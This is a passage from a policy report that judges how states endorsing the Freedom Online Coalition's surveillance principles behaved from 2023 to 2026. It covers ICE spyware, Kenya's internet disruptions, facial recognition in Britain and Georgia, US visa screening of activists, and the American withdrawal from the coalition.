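Lyons did not name the tool either. NPR's *ICE acknowledges it is using powerful spyware* (2026) took the letter as the first sign that ICE was using Graphite, but by May NPR considered that an open question. Procurement records show that ICE had closed out the Paragon contract on 20 January. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, told NPR that ICE had no relationship with Paragon or the company that acquired it. The department would not say whether agents still had access to Paragon's tools, perhaps through a third party, or whether ICE was using another vendor.

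ICE has shown little of the transparency that the principles call for. Lyons wrote that any use would comply with the Constitution, but he did not say whether agents would need a warrant or could use the tool inside the United States. Rep. Summer Lee's office, one of the Democratic offices that had asked about the spyware, complained that the reply did not include the documents needed to check ICE's safeguards. When 404 Media reported on the first records from its lawsuit in *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract*, ICE had released 77 of 673 potentially relevant pages, most of them heavily redacted.

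Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, followed up in a letter on 23 July 2026 (HSGAC, 2026). He asked how many times ICE had used Graphite, against whom and under what authority, and requested the agency's compliance reports under the executive order. Committee staff had first asked for a briefing in December 2025 and had still not received a substantive response.

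## How the endorsing states have behaved, 2023 to 2026

Nobody is responsible for checking whether the endorsing states follow the principles, and no endorsing state appears to have published an account of how it has put them into practice. Anyone judging their conduct has to rely on court rulings, regulators' findings and campaigners' research, very little of which assesses governments against the principles.

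### What happened to the accountability plans

The coalition tried to tighten its own rules. In March 2023, while the Advisory Network was discussing how to hold members to account, the governments were reviewing a draft revision of the Terms of Reference, the coalition's rulebook. The draft replaced "peer learning" with a "periodic review of member commitments", according to minutes from the Freedom Online Coalition. Denmark asked how often the reviews would happen, and the United States replied that there was no set schedule. Denmark preferred learning sessions and suggested one on Tunisia. The Freedom Online Coalition's *Strategy & Coordination Meeting, June 2023* (2023) records that the American official Scott Busby told members that month that the revision was partly a response to the Advisory Network's calls for transparency and accountability.

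The Terms of Reference that the Freedom Online Coalition (2023) adopted in August do not include the periodic review. Instead, members "may" hold a peer-learning session, after which they issue a public statement but normally keep the minutes private. The terms do include the American proposal on UN reporting, so members now commit to reporting on themselves through the Universal Periodic Review and similar existing procedures. Under the Universal Periodic Review, each country is reviewed only about every five years, and the Netherlands had already pointed out that internet freedom rarely comes up there.

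Expulsion is the only serious sanction in the coalition's rules. The chair or the Steering Committee can call for a review of a member's compliance and write a report, to which the member can respond. If the committee concludes that the membership should end, it puts the question to all the other members under the silence procedure. One objection stops the expulsion, unless the committee then calls a secret vote. The coalition would announce an expulsion on its website but keep everything else confidential, so the public would not learn of a review that ended in a warning. There is no sign that the coalition has expelled any member. Wikipedia's article *Freedom Online Coalition* listed the United States as the only former member in March 2026.

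A review would not measure the member against the Guiding Principles, because they are not among the documents that members promise to implement. To act on abusive surveillance, the committee would have to rely on a more general document, such as the founding declaration. The committee has no authority over endorsing states outside the coalition, such as Albania and Kosovo.

Applicants to the coalition undergo a human rights review that existing members do not routinely face. The Support Unit writes a report on each applicant's record, drawing on independent sources such as *Freedom on the Net*, an annual index by the US organisation Freedom House.

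Diplomats have reasons to avoid criticising fellow members publicly. When members discussed how to respond to urgent violations in June 2023, Germany argued that naming and shaming would not change states' behaviour and preferred to raise problems discreetly. It was talking about states in general, but the argument is stronger for fellow members, whose consent a government needs for its next joint statement. By May 2024 the Advisory Network was busy with UN negotiations, its own recruitment and the human rights records of countries hosting internet conferences. The summary of its session in the Freedom Online Coalition's *Strategy & Coordination Meeting, May 2024* (2024) has no item on members' own surveillance, though someone may have raised it in passing.

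### Internet controls: Kenya

Some members have done badly on the Freedom House index that the coalition uses to vet applicants. Half of the 18 countries rated "free" lost ground in the 2025 edition, and Georgia, Germany and the United States fell furthest among them, according to TechRadar's *Global internet freedoms deteriorated (again) in 2025* (2025). Freedom House recorded the steepest fall of all in Kenya. The index also covers matters such as arrests for online speech, so a lower score does not by itself mean that a government broke the principles. Kenya's record on internet controls is more direct evidence of whether it followed them.

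In November 2024 Kenya's Communications Authority told mobile operators to block the messaging app Telegram during national school exams, to stop people sharing leaked papers. Before the principles came out, Adegoke had listed exam cheating among the "silliest" reasons for which African governments had cut off the internet, speaking on the panel in DFRLab's *Wendy Sherman on the United States’ priorities as it takes the helm* (2023).

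The block was disproportionate, since it cut off every Telegram user in the country to deal with a small number of cheats. It is harder to call it a breach of the principles, because the governments made proportionality optional and limited the principles to internet controls that a government uses to suppress human rights. A regulator that wants honest exams can deny any such purpose, so the block probably falls outside the scope clause, even though the coalition condemns this kind of measure elsewhere.

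The disruption of 25 June 2024 was more serious. Internet connections failed for several hours while crowds protested against a tax bill and some protesters stormed parliament. The regulator had said the day before that it did not intend to shut down the internet, and operators blamed faults in undersea cables, but Freedom House concluded that the authorities had cut access. If so, Kenya breached the principles under any interpretation. Lara had warned on the same panel that governments could pass off a shutdown as a technical failure. Because the principles are voluntary, they give nobody the power to demand the operators' records.

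Kenyan judges have offered more protection. In May 2025 the High Court temporarily barred the government and operators from interfering with internet access while it heard a challenge under the Kenyan constitution from groups including Paradigm Initiative, Adegoke's organisation.

### AI-driven video: France, Britain and Georgia

On 19 May 2023, seven weeks after endorsing the principles, France passed a law that allowed the police and transport operators to test algorithmic video surveillance at large events, including the 2024 Paris Olympics. The software looks for things such as abandoned bags, dangerous crowding or someone walking against the flow. The government argued that officers could not watch thousands of screens at once. Parliament ruled out facial recognition and other biometric identification, and the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, upheld the scheme.

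France's cameras are easy to reconcile with the principles because they have a legal basis and do not identify anyone. Either fact places them outside the second area of concern. Critics mainly worried that a temporary experiment would become permanent. In April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck down an extension because parliament had attached it to an unrelated transport law. The government then sought another extension in a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

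British police use live facial recognition to identify people. London's Metropolitan Police says the technology helps it catch dangerous offenders. No British statute deals specifically with live facial recognition, so the police rely on their general powers, together with human rights, equality and data protection law. In December 2025 the government began consulting on a dedicated legal framework.

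In August 2025 the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the official equality regulator, argued that the Metropolitan Police's policy was unlawful because it was incompatible with the rights to privacy, expression and assembly. The force said its use was lawful and proportionate. The principles' scope clause covers video surveillance only where it lacks an appropriate legal basis, so whether the principles apply depends partly on who is right.

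Campaigners object to police facial recognition even where it has a clear legal basis. The civil liberties network INCLO points out in its *Written Submission for Thematic Report by United Nations Special Rapporteur* that the software may process the face of everybody at a demonstration, even though the watchlist might contain only one person. The submission has sections on facial recognition in Argentina, Canada, Ireland and Kenya, all of which endorsed the principles. In *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026), the London campaign group Privacy International includes Britain, alongside Brazil and Israel, in its examples of authoritarian facial recognition.

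Georgia is the worst of the three cases, though the evidence is less formal. Since mass protests began in Tbilisi in late 2024, journalists and human rights groups have reported that police use facial recognition cameras to identify demonstrators and then fine them for blocking the road. Parliament raised the fine tenfold in December 2024, to 5,000 lari (about $1,800). The government presents this as ordinary enforcement of public order, and a law authorises the fines. But under the principles, governments should also not use these technologies to discourage people from exercising their rights, and Georgia is doing so if the reports are accurate.

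Another voluntary body has been much tougher on Georgia. The Open Government Partnership, in which governments and civil society groups work on transparency, temporarily suspended the country in 2023 and gave it until the end of 2025 to repeal repressive laws and protect free assembly, according to InterPressNews' *NGOs*. Civil society assessors reported in Open Government Partnership's *CS Assessment of Compliance with Steering Committee Resolution 1* (2026) that the government had not withdrawn the laws, and the partnership suspended Georgia. A body without legal powers can therefore set public conditions for a member and act when the member misses them, but the coalition has not publicly done so.

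### Where binding law now applies

The EU's AI Act has regulated some of the surveillance covered by the principles since 2 February 2025. It bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places, with exceptions.

| | Guiding Principles | EU AI Act, for live identification by police |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding |
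| Permitted purposes | Any that are lawful and appropriate | Finding missing people and victims of certain crimes; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; locating suspects in listed serious crimes |
| Necessity | Optional | Strict necessity |
| Approval | None | A court or independent authority, beforehand except in urgent cases |
| Impact assessment | Not mentioned | Compulsory |

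An EU country must also pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions. The ban applies to 18 of the 44 endorsing states. Twenty belong to the EU, but Denmark and Ireland are exempt through their opt-outs from EU policing law. The Act does not apply to national security work, and police can search recorded footage for a face under looser rules.

The ban would not have changed any of the three video cases. France's software does not identify people, and Britain and Georgia are outside the EU. Both, however, are among the 28 endorsing states that answer to the European Court of Human Rights. In July 2023 that court ruled against Russia over a man who travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester. The police had used facial recognition to find him, and the judges found that this violated his rights to privacy and free expression. A demonstrator fined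 in Tbilisi could cite that judgment in court, but would achieve very little by citing the principles.

### Data analytics: the United States

The Trump administration began revoking the visas of foreign students and academics in March 2025 over pro-Palestinian activism. Axios reported that the State Department planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. At a trial in Boston that July, a senior immigration official testified that his analysts had worked through a list of more than 5,000 names. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, a website that profiles people it accuses of hatred of Israel or Jews. The analysts wrote reports on 100 to 200 of the people listed.

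The administration said it was enforcing immigration law and protecting national security, and denied having a policy of deporting people for their opinions. Judge William Young rejected this account in September 2025. He ruled that officials had deliberately targeted non-citizens for their political speech to frighten others into silence, and had violated the First Amendment.

The purpose Young described is almost exactly the one in the third area of concern, which covers targeting perceived opponents as a means of social and political control. It is less clear that the tools fit, because a team of analysts looking up names from a website might not count as "big data analytics", whereas automated screening of social media accounts would. A government lawyer could rely on that distinction, but it would be a poor defence for the country that led the drafting. Of all these cases, this is the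 one where an endorsing state's conduct, as a court found it, comes closest to what the governments said they were against.

Courts in Kenya and the United States restrained government surveillance by applying their national constitutions. France's parliament put its ban on facial recognition in a bill it was already debating when the principles came out. Nobody involved seems to have credited the principles. The Biden administration paused the Paragon contract under the executive order on spyware.

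### The American withdrawal

The United States initially stayed in the coalition after President Donald Trump returned to office. It was still attending Steering Committee meetings in May 2025, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #4 2025* (2025). By then the Secretary of State was reviewing American membership of every international organisation, on Trump's orders.

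On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), that told agencies to leave 66 bodies, 35 of them outside the UN. The list included the coalition and the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. The commission had criticised Georgia's repressive laws. Trump wrote that membership of the listed bodies was contrary to American interests.

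The administration gave no separate reason for leaving the coalition. According to Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats*, it described the 66 bodies collectively as "redundant in their scope, mismanaged, unnecessary, wasteful", among other criticisms, and complained of progressive ideology. The article suggests that the withdrawal probably stemmed from a general retreat from human rights bodies and the administration's dislike of work on disinformation. It also notes the irony of leaving a coalition that exists largely to oppose censorship, which the administration says it opposes too.

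The United States gave formal notice of its withdrawal in a letter of 10 February to Switzerland, the chair for 2026. The Freedom Online Coalition (2026) replied publicly that it regretted the decision, remained open to American re-engagement and would continue its work. Just Security had put the membership at 42 governments before the exit, and the Nigerian group Media Rights Agenda later put it at 41, so 41 is the most likely figure for late 2026.

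Neither Trump's memorandum nor the coalition's notice mentions the Guiding Principles, so the American endorsement seems to stand, at least formally. Endorsement does not depend on membership, since eight governments endorsed the text without belonging to the coalition. There is also no procedure for withdrawing an endorsement. In practice, the exit removed what little leverage the coalition had over the United States, because the coalition can no longer review American conduct and American diplomats no longer have to attend meetings about it.

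Critics were more worried about the signal the withdrawal sent. Konstantinos Komaitis (2026), an internet policy analyst who had served on the Advisory Network, predicted in *Trump Ends America's Leadership on Internet Freedom* that the coalition would survive and might even become more genuinely shared among its members. But he thought its statements would carry less weight without a power that could back them with trade, security and aid. Linzer and Bhatia (2026), two analysts at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, argued in *The U.S. Heel Turn on International Cooperation* that the withdrawal would also encourage authoritarian governments to fill the gap.

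### Is a forum enough?

In March 2023, Adegoke thought the coalition's texts were good, but he wanted the governments leading the coalition to show that they applied them themselves. In Nigeria, he said, anyone who raises human rights in a discussion of surveillance is asked whether they want terrorists to kill everyone. A campaigner in that position needs an example of a government that faces real threats and still accepts limits on surveillance.

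Starzak expected less of the coalition. She said on the same panel that officials within a government disagree, and that a forum on human rights online gives them a position to take home to colleagues who see things differently. She thought it was worth having, even though it would never solve everything.

There is decent evidence for her view. Linzer and Bhatia describe the coalition's work during negotiations on the UN Cybercrime Convention, which Russia had proposed and the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Members publicly committed to protecting human rights in the talks, and the Advisory Network gave campaigners direct access to government representatives. The result disappointed them but was better than Russia's original plan, and none of this required the coalition to have enforcement powers.

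The cybercrime talks were about resisting someone else's text, but the Guiding Principles cover what the endorsing states do to people within their own reach. Starzak's mechanism is weaker here because diplomats attend the coalition's meetings, while police forces, interior ministries and telecoms regulators run the cameras and order the blocks. An official can take the principles home and find that nobody there has any reason to listen. New Zealand suggested in June 2023 that the coalition assess whether its joint statements had any effect, and the Guiding Principles would be a good place to start.

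Adegoke's argument is stronger on surveillance. His request is also quite modest and does not require an enforcement body. One leading government could publish an account of how its police meet each of the nine principles, including where they fall short, which campaigners in Lagos or Nairobi could then show to a minister. In 2023 the United States was the obvious candidate, but a minister can now cite the American visa cases as a precedent for surveillance.
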